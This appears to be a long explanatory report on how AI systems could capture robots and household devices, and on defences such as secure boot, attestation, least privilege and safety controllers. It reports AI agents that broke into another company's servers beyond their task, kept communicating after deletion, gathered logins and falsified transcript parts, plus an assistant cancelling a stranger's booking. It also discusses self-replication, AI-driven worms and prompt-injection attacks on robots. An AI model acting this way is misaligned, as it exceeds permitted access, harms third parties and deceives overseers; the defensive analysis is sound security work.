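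Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so their account of the agents' reasoning may be wrong in its details. The central facts are much better established, because Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

The incident is strong evidence for the first requirement. The agents found new flaws in real systems and combined them over several days without a person choosing the steps. They also divided the work, with one agent sending hundreds of assignments to others. But they often got in each other's way, and OpenAI says they did not behave as a single coherent intelligence.

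### Running outside its own computers

An AI system that has captured a device can either stay in a data centre and send it orders, as a botnet operator does, or copy itself onto the device and run there. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the agents in the Hugging Face incident did the former. They kept running on OpenAI's own computers while they sent commands to other machines.

OpenAI could therefore stop them by ending the test runs, once it noticed what they were doing. It detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The agents' shared work had also outlasted individual runs. In early July, OpenAI unknowingly deleted an earlier collection of their messages while repairing a service. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine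 autonomy* reports that agents found another way to communicate within two days.

Copying itself would be harder for a model. It would have to obtain its own weights, find computers powerful enough to run them, install everything and keep it working. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested these abilities separately, with 86 tasks in 20 groups. Given ten tries at a task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups, or in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. It could rent cloud computers and copy poorly protected weights, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now far behind the best models, so the benchmark is more useful as a list of the necessary steps than as an estimate of what models can do today. Success at separate tasks also doesn't show that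 a model could do all of them in sequence while somebody was trying to stop it.

Household devices would run such a copy very slowly. A large model spread over 100 vacuums would need almost nine seconds per token. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Even if the model wrote only a tenth of those tokens and read the rest instantly, the same work would take the vacuums about two years. An AI system that captured devices would therefore probably run its model on other computers, and whoever ran those computers could cut off its access.

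Open models may weaken that protection. The NCSC cites AISI's estimate that models anyone can download lag the best ones by four to six months, and it expects downloadable models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. Such a model would not have to steal its own weights, because they would be on a public website, and its developer could not stop it by closing an account.

### Worms that choose their own attack

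An ordinary worm carries a fixed method of attack, so fixing the flaw it uses stops it. A worm driven by a language model could examine each device and try whichever flaw was still open. Suppose there are $k$ usable flaws, and owners have fixed each one on a share $v$ of the devices, independently of the others. A device is then safe only if its owner has fixed all $k$, so the number of further devices that each captured one takes over falls from $R$ to

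$$R' = R\,(1 - v^k)$$

Suppose 90% of the robots have any given fix in the warehouse where each captured robot led to six more. With one flaw, $R'$ is 0.6 and the outbreak dies out, but with five flaws it is about 2.5 and the outbreak grows. In practice, robots that get one update usually get the others too, which would make the difference smaller.

But the worm needs access to a model. If each robot runs its own copy, the model has to be small and may be too weak to find a way into the next robot. If the robots consult a large model on a server, blocking that server leaves the worm with only the methods it already carries. No public experiment appears to have shown a worm of this kind spreading among robots or household devices, so nobody has measured which limit matters more.

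### Whether an AI system would want devices

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system would seek resources whatever its goal, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A system that plays chess, proves theorems or makes paperclips can do more of its task with more computers, money and materials, so it has a reason to seek them even if it doesn't value them in themselves. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would have some of the same intermediate ones.

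The core of the argument is easy to express. Let $A$ be the set of plans a system can carry out now, $A'$ the larger set it could carry out with extra resources, and $U(a)$ how well a plan $a$ serves its goal. Since $A'$ includes everything in $A$,

$$\max_{a \in A'} U(a) \geq \max_{a \in A} U(a)$$

for any goal. But the inequality says only that free resources do no harm. Taking a device costs effort and may alert people who can shut the system down. It makes sense only if

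$$\max_{a \in A'} U(a) - \max_{a \in A} U(a) > c + qL$$

where $c$ is the cost of taking the device, $q$ is the chance that people notice, and $L$ is what the system would then lose.

An AI system that wants computing power would gain little from taking over a kitchen arm, because data-centre chips are much better and it could rent them or use a stolen key to access them. The risk could be large, since every captured arm is another chance for an owner or a maker to notice something odd. A system that reasons well about resources would therefore leave most household devices alone. This argument is weaker for a system that has lost access to data centres. A thousand devices with different owners might then be worth having to store data or relay messages, even though they are slow.

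The Hugging Face incident gives the argument some support. OpenAI says that some agents stopped considering their own exercises and began collecting access, logins and information that might be useful to the group. That is close to what Omohundro predicted, although it grew out of an assigned task and does not show that the model had a lasting goal of its own. The agents went after servers and accounts, which also fits the reply. But they were working on software exercises and may never have come across a robot, so the incident does not show that they would have ignored one.

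### Why bodies might matter more than computers

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that robots would be valuable to an AI attacker for a different reason. A robot would let artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a person using it, act on the physical world. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

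They give several reasons for concern. Robots are networked computers, so intruders can take them over. Large numbers may share one vulnerability, and an AGI could direct many of them at once, which a human attacker could hardly do. General-purpose robots can do far more damage than specialised ones, because an attacker could use the same movements that make them useful for many jobs. Robots in the United States may also come to outnumber the officials responsible for protecting people from them. In their worst case, robots and driverless vehicles launch a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, carrying explosives to fuel tanks and blocking the roads that emergency services need.

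The paper reports no experiments and gives no probabilities. Vermeer and colleagues also think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if makers applied them properly. Their port attack requires large numbers of mobile, dexterous robots and someone to supply explosives, so a kitchen arm bolted to a worktop could not take part in it.

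RAND's reasoning still holds even if data-centre computers are better, because an AI system has no hands. A robot arm would only save a human burglar a journey, but it would let an AI system move things itself. The system could instead pay people to move them, which would often be easier than capturing a robot, but people may ask questions, refuse or go to the police.

Vermeer and colleagues add that a robot without the computing power to run a large AGI model is probably less useful to such an attacker. An AI system could still direct a simple robot over the network, but only until somebody disconnected it, whereas a robot that carried the whole model could keep operating. Current robot computers have too little memory for the largest models, so this danger lies mostly in the future.

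### Operating an unfamiliar body

A remote model would be too slow to control every movement of a humanoid, which has to correct its balance continuously. But a captured robot already has a controller that can make it walk or grip. The attacking system only has to work out which commands the controller accepts and send them in a sensible order.

General language models can do at least part of this without training on the particular robot. For example, the Jackal that Robey and colleagues attacked used GPT-4o, a general assistant, as its planner. GR00T 2's interface for AI agents allows the same arrangement.

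Two experiments from 2025 suggest how well this worked with the models of that time. *Butter-Bench*, by the company Andon Labs, had language models control a wheeled household robot for tasks involved in delivering butter. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most to plan a series of movements through a space and to understand what people around them needed. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch*, two teams of employees who weren't robotics specialists programmed a robot dog to fetch a ball. The team that could use Claude, Anthropic's model, completed more of the tasks and took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which an intruder would also have to do, but people handled the dog and decided what to try.

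Later models may well do better on both. But an AI system would still have to learn some things by trial, such as how firmly a particular gripper holds an envelope. A thousand one-minute attempts would take one arm almost 17 hours, and the owner would probably notice. A system that controlled a thousand identical arms could make one attempt with each and combine the results. The fourth requirement may therefore become easier to meet as a takeover spreads.

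### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no public record of an AI system taking over a robot, vehicle or appliance without a person telling it to. The nearest cases fall into the other two categories:

| Case | What a person asked for | What the AI system did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Help connecting a vacuum to a game controller | Worked out how the app reached DJI's servers | Tool |
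| G1 humanoid | An attack on Unitree's servers from inside the robot | Found a key but failed to log in | Tool |
| Zero Energy | Control of a simulated company's research systems | Gained it | Tool |
| Fitness class in Australia | A better place on a waiting list | Cancelled a stranger's booking | Exceeded its task |
| Hugging Face | Solutions to security exercises | Broke into another company's servers | Exceeded its task |

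The Australian case, which Axios describes, involved an ordinary personal assistant and a booking system that let one customer cancel another's reservation. More serious examples have come up in testing. In an AISI evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, models went beyond the permitted targets 19 times, although the instructions named several systems as off limits. OpenAI reports that two of these events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. All 19 took place inside simulated networks.

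An AI system could go beyond its task in much the same way by using a physical device. A household assistant asked to find a lost parcel might discover that the neighbour's doorbell camera accepts a factory password, and use the camera to look for the parcel. The assistant would have taken over a device that nobody told it to use, even though it had no plan to acquire devices.

Some cases may have gone unrecognised, because an owner who notices a takeover might not be able to tell who or what was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later. Investigators could then read the agents' reasoning, whereas the owner of a hijacked vacuum would have, at best, a list of network connections. Even the agents' records were not fully reliable, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7%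 of the transcripts they evaluated.

People already use AI systems for attacks. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though it doesn't say how much the AI contributed. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to deploy groups of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, this time on purpose. Such an attacker doesn't need to work out what an AI system would want, because he can tell the agents what he wants, such as a view into other people's kitchens.

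## Keeping intruders out of the device

The maker of the kitchen arm can add checks when the arm starts, when it contacts the cloud, when a command arrives, while its programs run, and when it installs an update. No single check covers all of these points. Most known takeovers went through a point where the maker had no check or only a partial one.

### Secure boot

Secure boot is a start-up procedure that runs each piece of software only if it has a valid signature. The maker signs the software with a private key, and the arm checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who replaced the public key could make the arm accept software they had signed themselves, so the arm needs a fixed way to recognise the right key. Makers write a fingerprint of the public key into one-time programmable memory, where a bit can't be changed back once it is set. The RP2350, a microcontroller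 from Raspberry Pi, works this way, as Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) explains.

On the arm, the procedure would go like this:

1. The processor runs a small program from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can alter after manufacture.
2. This program computes the fingerprint of the public key supplied with the start-up software and compares it with the one in the one-time memory.
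3. If they match, it uses the key to check the next program, the bootloader.
4. The bootloader checks the operating system.
5. The operating system checks the robot's other programs and the model file before loading them.

Each stage starts the next piece of software, $S_{i+1}$, only if

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,\ H(S_{i+1}),\ \sigma_{i+1}) = \text{true}$$

where $pk$ is the public key, $H$ computes a fingerprint and $\sigma_{i+1}$ is the signature. If the maker stops at step 4, an intruder with root access can still replace the model, or add a program that starts with the system.

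Checking a whole model before every start could be slow, since the files for GR00T N1.7 come to about 6.5 gigabytes. Engineers can instead divide the files into 4-kilobyte blocks and compute a fingerprint for each, which gives about 1.6 million fingerprints. They then group the fingerprints by 128 and compute a new one for each group. After three rounds of grouping, a single fingerprint remains, and the maker signs only that one. The arm can then check blocks individually as it reads them.

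Software with a valid signature can still contain mistakes, just as signed weights can contain a backdoor. The buffer overflow in the G1 humanoid was in Unitree's own program, so secure boot would have started that program as usual.

The program that checks the signatures can be faulty too. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) concerns four of the company's chips for small connected devices. In the signature method they use, a signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, which must satisfy

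$$1 \leq r, s \leq n-1$$

where $n$ is a constant of the method. The chips' ROM did not check this range properly and could accept an invalid signature. An attacker first had to be able to replace the firmware in the chip's storage, so the flaw was mainly useful for staying in a device.

Errors in ROM are permanent because no update can rewrite it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports such an error in older iPhone chips. Attackers need physical access to the phone to exploit the error.

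A later stage of the start-up can also fail. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project on which most server firmware is based. According to IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI*, Google found the flaw independently and, in a laboratory test, started an unsigned operating system without secure boot blocking it. The attacker has to reach the machine while it is starting over a network. A kitchen arm normally starts from its own storage, so the flaw probably matters more for the servers that support it.

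### Remote attestation

Secure boot doesn't tell the maker's cloud which software an arm is running. The cloud might want to know before it gives the arm a login for the planner. Remote attestation lets the arm prove it:

1. A server, called the verifier, sends the arm a random number $r$ that it has never used before.
2. The arm looks up a value that it built while starting. Before each piece of software ran, the arm added that software's fingerprint to the value: $m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(S_i))$.
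3. A protected part of the chip signs the final value together with the random number, using a private key that belongs to this arm alone: $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m_n \,\|\, r)$.
4. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a known arm, that $r$ is the number it just sent, and that $m_n$ matches an approved set of software.

The random number stops an intruder from recording a good answer and sending it again after changing the software. A malicious program can't hide its own fingerprint, because in step 2 the arm adds the fingerprint to the value before the program runs, and later software can add to the value but not reset it.

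Caliptra, an open-source security design for chips, includes this procedure. The CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that develops Caliptra, requires it to store the measurements and report them in signed statements that depend on a secret unique to each chip.

But $m_n$ describes the software as it was when the arm loaded it. If an intruder later exploits a buffer overflow, the arm can still give the correct answer. Restarting the arm would clear a program that exists only in memory, as restarting devices did with Mirai, but would not fix the flaw. Attestation also can't detect a stranger steering the arm through an open administration page, because the software is still what the maker approved.

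The comparison is harder for robots sold to developers, because a buyer of the EDU version of a Unitree robot may install new programs every day, and Unitree can't approve every one. Unitree could limit attestation to the parts that users have no reason to change, such as the operating system and the updater.

### A separate key for each device

Attestation works only if each arm has its own private key. If all arms shared one, an intruder could extract it from an arm they had bought and use it to impersonate any other. UniPwn, the flaw in Unitree's Bluetooth set-up, depended on a shared key.

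Researchers at Ledger Donjon used laser pulses to recover a secret from an RP2350 chip whose debugging functions had been permanently turned off. They needed physical access to the chip, had to damage it in preparation, and used about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. If 50,000 robots shared that secret, the equipment would cost $5 per robot. If each robot had its own secret, the attacker would have to get hold of every robot and repeat the work, so even a fairly weak safeguard would protect most owners.

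A key identifies a device or a customer but doesn't settle what that device or customer may do. Each Shark vacuum had its own certificate, and one vacuum's certificate could still command another. The cloud therefore also needs a list $O$ of which account owns which device, and should pass on a request from account $a$ to device $d$ only if

$$(a, d) \in O$$

The rule has to cover reading data as well as sending commands, since an outsider who only receives the camera images can already do much of the harm. The maker also has to decide how a pair gets onto the list. It could require the first owner to press a button or enter a code printed on the arm's base. A factory reset should delete the pair when the owner sells the arm, so that the seller can't keep looking into the buyer's kitchen.

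The arm can add a check of its own, so that an error in the cloud doesn't give strangers control. The owner's phone signs each command in the form

$$c = (d, x, k, t)$$

Here $d$ names the device, $x$ is the action, $k$ is a number that the phone uses only once, and $t$ is the time when the command expires. The arm carries out the command only if the signature is the owner's, $d$ matches its own name, $k$ is new and $t$ has not passed. The expiry time matters more for a robot than for a bank transfer, because an order to close the drawer may be harmless when the owner gives it but dangerous ten minutes later if a child has a hand inside.

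Even with such signatures, a poorly secured message broker like DJI's could deliver messages to the wrong people. Those people could not write valid commands, but they could watch the video unless the device also encrypted it for the owner's phone.

Even designers of specialised security hardware can forget one of these conditions. OSV's *Production Debug-Unlock Token Verification Missing Device Binding* describes a fault in how Caliptra handled tokens that open a chip for debugging. Caliptra did not check which chip a token named, so a token for one chip also worked on others in the same group. A random challenge still prevented anyone from reusing an old token, and an attacker also needed access to the service that signs the tokens, so the practical damage was small.

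Settings can switch off a security check that the programmers wrote correctly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects and found 94 combinations of settings that silently disabled a security control. In one case, two settings together made a server accept connections from anyone, although its administrator had set it to require certificates. The conflict had been in the software for 21 years. A maker should therefore test its cloud by trying to connect without a certificate, and then with another device's certificate.

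### Least privilege

Some intruders will get past all of these checks, and others will only need to show the model a card. Least privilege limits what they gain. Each program gets the permissions its job requires and no others:

| Program on the arm | What it needs | What it should not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Camera images, the instruction, a way to propose movements | Open network connections, read logins, install software |
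| Cloud link | A connection to the maker's servers | Read the weights, write to the start-up files |
| Motor controller | Proposed movements, joint readings | Use the internet |
| Updater | Permission to replace system software | Accept unsigned files, take orders from the model |

The operating system enforces these limits. An engineer can run each program under a separate user account, give it access to only certain folders, and block the system functions it never uses. If someone then gets the model to try to fetch a program from the internet, the operating system blocks the attempt regardless of the model's output. It is therefore a much firmer barrier than an instruction telling the model not to install software.

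Darknavy's researchers gained root access to a Unitree humanoid with one sentence. If the software around its model had accepted only a short list of actions, such as walking or waving, that sentence could at worst have triggered one of those actions at the wrong moment.

A model that uses a planner in the cloud needs the network, but it doesn't need to be able to connect to any address. The cloud link can hold the login and pass a limited number of the model's questions to one fixed address. An intruder who controls the model could still misuse the planner within that limit, but couldn't copy the login or contact the family's file storage.

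The same idea applies to code that strangers can reach before they log in. In Anthropic's study, all 11 projects that meant to restrict functions to logged-in users had mistakenly left some code reachable before login. These mistakes were not enough for an attack on their own. But according to Help Net Security, the developers of OpenSSH, a common program for remote access, reduced the code that a stranger can reach by about a fifth by moving some checks earlier. They didn't have to find a flaw in that code first.

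Least privilege fails if an intruder finds a flaw in the core of the operating system, because the core enforces the limits. Least privilege also can't take away what a program needs for its job, such as the ability of the arm's model to move the arm.

### ROS 2 and its security extension

In many robots, programs exchange messages through ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System. By default, any program that can reach the robot's network can join this exchange, read the camera data and send movement commands.

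SROS2 is a set of tools that turns on the security functions of DDS, the messaging standard beneath ROS 2. The maker creates a certificate authority, which issues each program a key and a certificate. A signed permissions file lists the topics that the program may read or write. When two programs connect, they check each other's certificates and permissions and then agree on keys to encrypt their messages. A stranger's laptop has no certificate, so it can't join. The permissions also apply least privilege to messaging, so the program that reads the camera, for example, can be barred from publishing to the motors.

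Researchers have found weaknesses in this design. White and colleagues showed in *Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems* (2019) that programs sent each other their permissions files unencrypted when they first connected, so an eavesdropper could learn which program controlled what and choose a target. Deng and colleagues built a formal model of the system in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022) and used a program to search it for violations of the intended rules. They found four vulnerabilities in SROS2 and confirmed on simulated and real robots that an attacker could gain unauthorised access or steal information.

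An attacker can also target the tools that create the keys. Sakib and colleagues (2025), in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, built a trojanised package, which looks like normal software but contains hidden malicious code. When a developer used it to create keys for a small self-driving vehicle, it also sent copies to the attacker. The attacker could then join the network as a legitimate program, make the vehicle brake or accelerate, and invent or hide stop signs. Every authentication check passed because the keys were real. Gong and colleagues class a trojanised SROS2 package as a supply-chain risk, which fits this attack because nobody had verified the package on the developer's computer.

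Encryption takes time, which may be one reason developers leave it off. Kim and colleagues found in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) that security increased delay and reduced throughput. The size of the effect depends on the hardware and the size of the messages. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has about 0.92 megabytes. Assuming the arm's computer can encrypt or decrypt a gigabyte a second, doing both adds about 1.8 milliseconds per image. That hardly matters next to the 126 milliseconds that GR00T N1.7 takes to produce a chunk of actions. Encryption delay could matter for a controller that corrects a humanoid's balance every millisecond, although those messages are far smaller than an image.

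There is less research on these questions than one would expect given their importance. Liu and colleagues found that middleware and networking are comparatively neglected, while work on defences concentrates on checking the robot's actions and monitoring it as it runs.

### Protecting the weights

Even if the model file is encrypted, an intruder with root access can read the decrypted weights in memory. Protected execution tries to prevent this by dividing the processor's work into two parts. On Arm chips, which most phones and many robots use, a feature called TrustZone separates a secure state from the ordinary one. An intruder who controls the ordinary operating system still can't use it to read memory that belongs to the secure state.

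Small hardware makes this difficult for a large model. Memory reserved for the secure state isn't available to anything else, and the chip that speeds up the model's arithmetic has to serve both states. Decrypting the weights repeatedly would be far too slow. Suppose the arm has 4 gigabytes of weights and decrypts 2 gigabytes a second. Decrypting them once adds two seconds to the start-up, but decrypting them for every token would add two seconds per token, compared with about 15 milliseconds to read the weights on an IGX T5000.

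TZ-LLM, a research system for phones and similar devices, avoids much of the waiting by decrypting the next weights while the processor works with the previous ones. In tests, the wait for the first token was up to 90.9% shorter than with a simple version of the same protection, and writing after that was up to 23.2% faster. A robot maker would need to know how much slower TZ-LLM is than an unprotected model, which these comparisons don't measure.

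Protecting the model's weights benefits the maker more than the owner. An intruder can still use the model on the device by sending it images and instructions, without seeing the weights. The protection does make it harder to compute adversarial patches or copy a secret model.

### Updates

When a researcher finds a flaw in the arm, an update is usually the only remedy. But the updater can replace any software on the arm, so if an intruder controls the updater, every other protection fails.

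The first safeguard is to sign updates. The arm should contain only the public key, which can check an update but not create one. Outsiders could obtain the key material of Unitree's update system, which in effect broke this separation. The maker should also keep the private key away from the computers that build the software. In the attack on Cline, the malicious package was included in an official release, so a signature applied automatically at the end would have certified it. If two people had each been required to approve the release with their own key, one of them might have noticed the package.

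Old versions need attention too, because their signatures stay valid. An intruder could install last year's firmware, which the maker really did sign, and use a flaw that the maker has since fixed. The arm can prevent this by storing the lowest acceptable version number, $v_{\min}$, in memory that only counts upwards. It installs version $v$ only if

$$v \geq v_{\min}$$

Blocking older versions conflicts with recovery. If a new version doesn't start, the arm should return to the previous one, or the owner is left with a machine that doesn't work. Makers can handle this by keeping two copies of the system. The arm installs the update over the unused copy, starts it on trial, and raises $v_{\min}$ only after the new version has worked for a while. During this trial, the arm can still return to the flawed version.

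Recovery also has to work when the installed software is malicious. Makris warned that a program hidden in a Unitree robot could block new firmware. An arm can get around such a program if its ROM or another protected part can start a small recovery system that fetches a signed update itself. The CHIPS Alliance lists updating and recovery among Caliptra's functions for similar reasons.

Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. Suppose a maker has 100,000 arms and first updates 1,000. If a fault shows itself on one arm in 500, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 reveals it is

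$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{1000} \approx 86\%$$

The trial would not detect malicious code set to activate on a later date. A slow rollout also leaves the other 99,000 arms with the old flaw. A week's trial would be too long in a warehouse where a worm could spread unless operators repaired robots within 1.7 days, so an urgent fix needs a faster schedule than a new feature.

Even a finished fix can take months to reach machines. EDK II's developers have corrected the flaw from 2008, but each server manufacturer has to adapt the correction to its own models and distribute it. IlSoftware.it reports that HPE and Supermicro have done so for several models, while progress varies at other companies. A robot built from several companies' parts has the same problem. A legal duty to provide updates doesn't by itself ensure that they are installed.

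### A flaw in Caliptra

All of these measures rely on hardware that checks signatures and stores keys correctly, called a root of trust. Caliptra is meant to provide one for processors and AI accelerators. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), an outside assessment that Microsoft commissioned, describes it as a design for data-centre chips. A kitchen arm probably doesn't contain it, but the servers that run the arm's planner might.

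On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, a study of how well its models find errors in which a program breaks its own rules without crashing. One such error was in Caliptra's update process. It could let the root of trust run unverified firmware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Caliptra's developers had patched the error before the study appeared.

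NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), published in August, fits that description and may concern the same flaw. The affected chips verified new firmware in memory and then loaded it from there, without checking that this was the protected area they were supposed to use. Another part of the system, if compromised, could therefore change the firmware between the check and the loading. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The usual remedy is to copy the firmware to memory that no other part of the system can write to, and check the copy.

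During attestation, the chip went on reporting the fingerprint of the firmware it had verified, although it was running something else. A verifier would have received a fresh, correctly signed report that was false, which is worse than attestation simply failing. Secure boot and attestation were not independent protections here, because both depended on the same measurement.

The flaw was hard to exploit because an attacker first had to compromise the firmware of a companion processor with access to the memory in question. Caliptra's developers rated its severity at 5.6 out of 10. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 as affected and 2.1.2 as safe. ROM can't be changed after a chip is made, so the new version presumably protects only future chips.

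OSV's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes another such error. Caliptra misread the result of one of its own functions, which allowed a companion processor's firmware to skip verification during an update. This error was in Caliptra's replaceable firmware, so an update could correct it.

Anthropic's models could find the flaw because the code was open source, and an attacker's model could search the same code. In the same study, models had to rediscover 21 known bugs from source code without hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, and the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, because newer models recalled several of the older bugs when asked. But of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five and Sonnet 4.5 found none. Makers can use such models to look for bugs before they fix a design in silicon,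 after which correcting the ROM is no longer cheap.

### Which measures would have stopped the known takeovers

The table assumes that the maker built each measure correctly. None of the measures would have stopped a misleading road sign, a backdoor in signed weights, or the malware that shipped in the firmware of the XCPE television boxes.

| Measure | Would have stopped | Would only have limited |
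|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | None of the known takeovers | UniPwn and the Go2 network flaw, by removing programs meant to survive a restart |
| Remote attestation | None of the known takeovers | UniPwn and UniBLEed, if the cloud cut off robots whose start-up software had changed |
| Separate key or password for each device | UniPwn, Mirai | None |
| Login and ownership checks | The Go2 network flaw, Vision 60, UniBLEed, DJI Romo, Shark | None |
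| Commands signed by the owner for one device and a limited time | Shark | DJI Romo, where strangers could still have watched the video |
| Least privilege | Root access by a spoken sentence; Cline, if applied to the model that sorted the issues | The Go2 network flaw, UniPwn, UniBLEed, Shark |
| SROS2 or similar protection for messages | The Go2 network flaw, but not the route through the phone app | None |
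| Encrypted weights | None, since no known takeover aimed at the weights | None |
| Two-person approval and staged release of updates | Possibly Cline | Cline, by reaching fewer computers before someone noticed |

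## Limiting what a captured controller can do

Even if an intruder has root access to the kitchen arm, or a card on the worktop has redirected its model, the maker can still limit the harm from bad motor commands. It can add a second controller that the intruder can't reach, or a check on what each plan would do. It can also install a model that can do little besides tidy a kitchen.

### A simple controller behind the complex one

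A safety controller is a separate, simpler controller that can overrule the main one to keep a machine within fixed limits. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential design, Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers can rarely prove that a complex controller will always behave well, but they can often prove it for a simple one. In Simplex, the complex controller runs the machine until the machine gets close to a state from which the simple controller could not recover, and then the simple controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the older 747's.

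On the kitchen arm, the simple controller might do nothing except brake. If the arm moves towards a person at speed $v$, slows down at rate $b$ and takes a time $\tau$ to react, it needs a stopping distance of

$$s = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

An arm moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 20 milliseconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, travels 12 centimetres before it stops. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 35 centimetres in that time, so the simple controller has to take over when the person is 47 centimetres away.

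Sha was concerned with software faults, but the rule works the same way whether a bad command comes from a bug, a backdoor or an intruder. The braking controller also doesn't read text or interpret requests, so nobody can manipulate it with words. It does need data on the person's position, preferably from its own sensor.

### Slowing down near a limit

An arm that brakes hard whenever someone comes near would be tiresome to work beside. A control barrier function slows it gradually instead. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the arm's state $x$ that is zero or more when the state is safe, and they allow only actions $u$ for which

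$$\dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number the engineers choose. The maximum speed at which the arm is allowed to approach the limit falls as the arm gets closer.

In one dimension, let $d$ be the arm's distance from a person standing still. The arm must stay at least 0.2 metres away, so $h = d - 0.2$. If the arm approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot{h} = -v$, and the condition becomes $v \leq \alpha(d - 0.2)$. The table uses $\alpha = 2$ per second and a captured model that always outputs a speed of 0.8 metres per second.

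| Distance to the person | Highest speed allowed | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 2.0 m/s | Moves at 0.8 m/s, as commanded |
| 0.6 m | 0.8 m/s | Moves at 0.8 m/s, as commanded |
| 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | Slows to 0.4 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.1 m/s | Slows to 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | Stops |

Even an arm that always moves at the highest speed allowed never crosses the limit, because $h$ then shrinks as $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it. If the person moves towards the arm at speed $w$, the condition becomes $v \leq \alpha(d-0.2) - w$. At 0.3 metres, with the person approaching at 0.5 metres per second, the highest speed allowed is −0.3 metres per second, so the arm has to back away at 0.3 metres per second or faster. If it can't, no action satisfies the condition, and the arm is no longer guaranteed to stay outside the limit.

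A robot arm can hit an obstacle with its elbow or with an object it is holding. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the condition to hundreds of points on the surface of the arm and on the object in its gripper. Its filter computes $h$ from depth-sensor data by solving an equation that makes $h$ zero on every obstacle and positive in free space. The filter then looks for joint speeds that satisfy the condition at every point and are as close as possible to the VLA's command. The VLA needs no retraining.

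In simulated kitchen-like clutter, the VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of attempts on its own and in 91.2% with the filter. It also completed slightly more tasks with the filter (55.5%) than without it (49.1%), because some collisions would have ended the attempt. But on tasks that varied which object the arm had to pick up, the filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%, partly because the model kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching. An earlier filter, which protects only the end of the arm, avoided collisions in fewer attempts (73.0%) but completed more tasks (68.1%).

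Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The VLA supplied a new chunk of actions ten times a second, and the filter corrected the movement 150 times a second. The set-up used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, which is expensive for a household product.

The filter's guarantee holds only if the sensors see every obstacle, the gripped object doesn't slip far, and the motors follow the corrected speeds closely. The arm has to touch the thing it picks up, so the filter ignores the object named in the task description. An attacker who could change that description might therefore be able to name another object, or perhaps a hand, and the filter would stop protecting it.

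### When the limits do not hold

A limit fails most simply when it runs on the computer the intruder controls. Laflamme inferred that root access on the G1 humanoid could be enough to disable collision detection. A control barrier running on that same computer would protect people from the model's mistakes but not from the intruder. The barrier needs its own processor, and every motor command has to pass through that processor.

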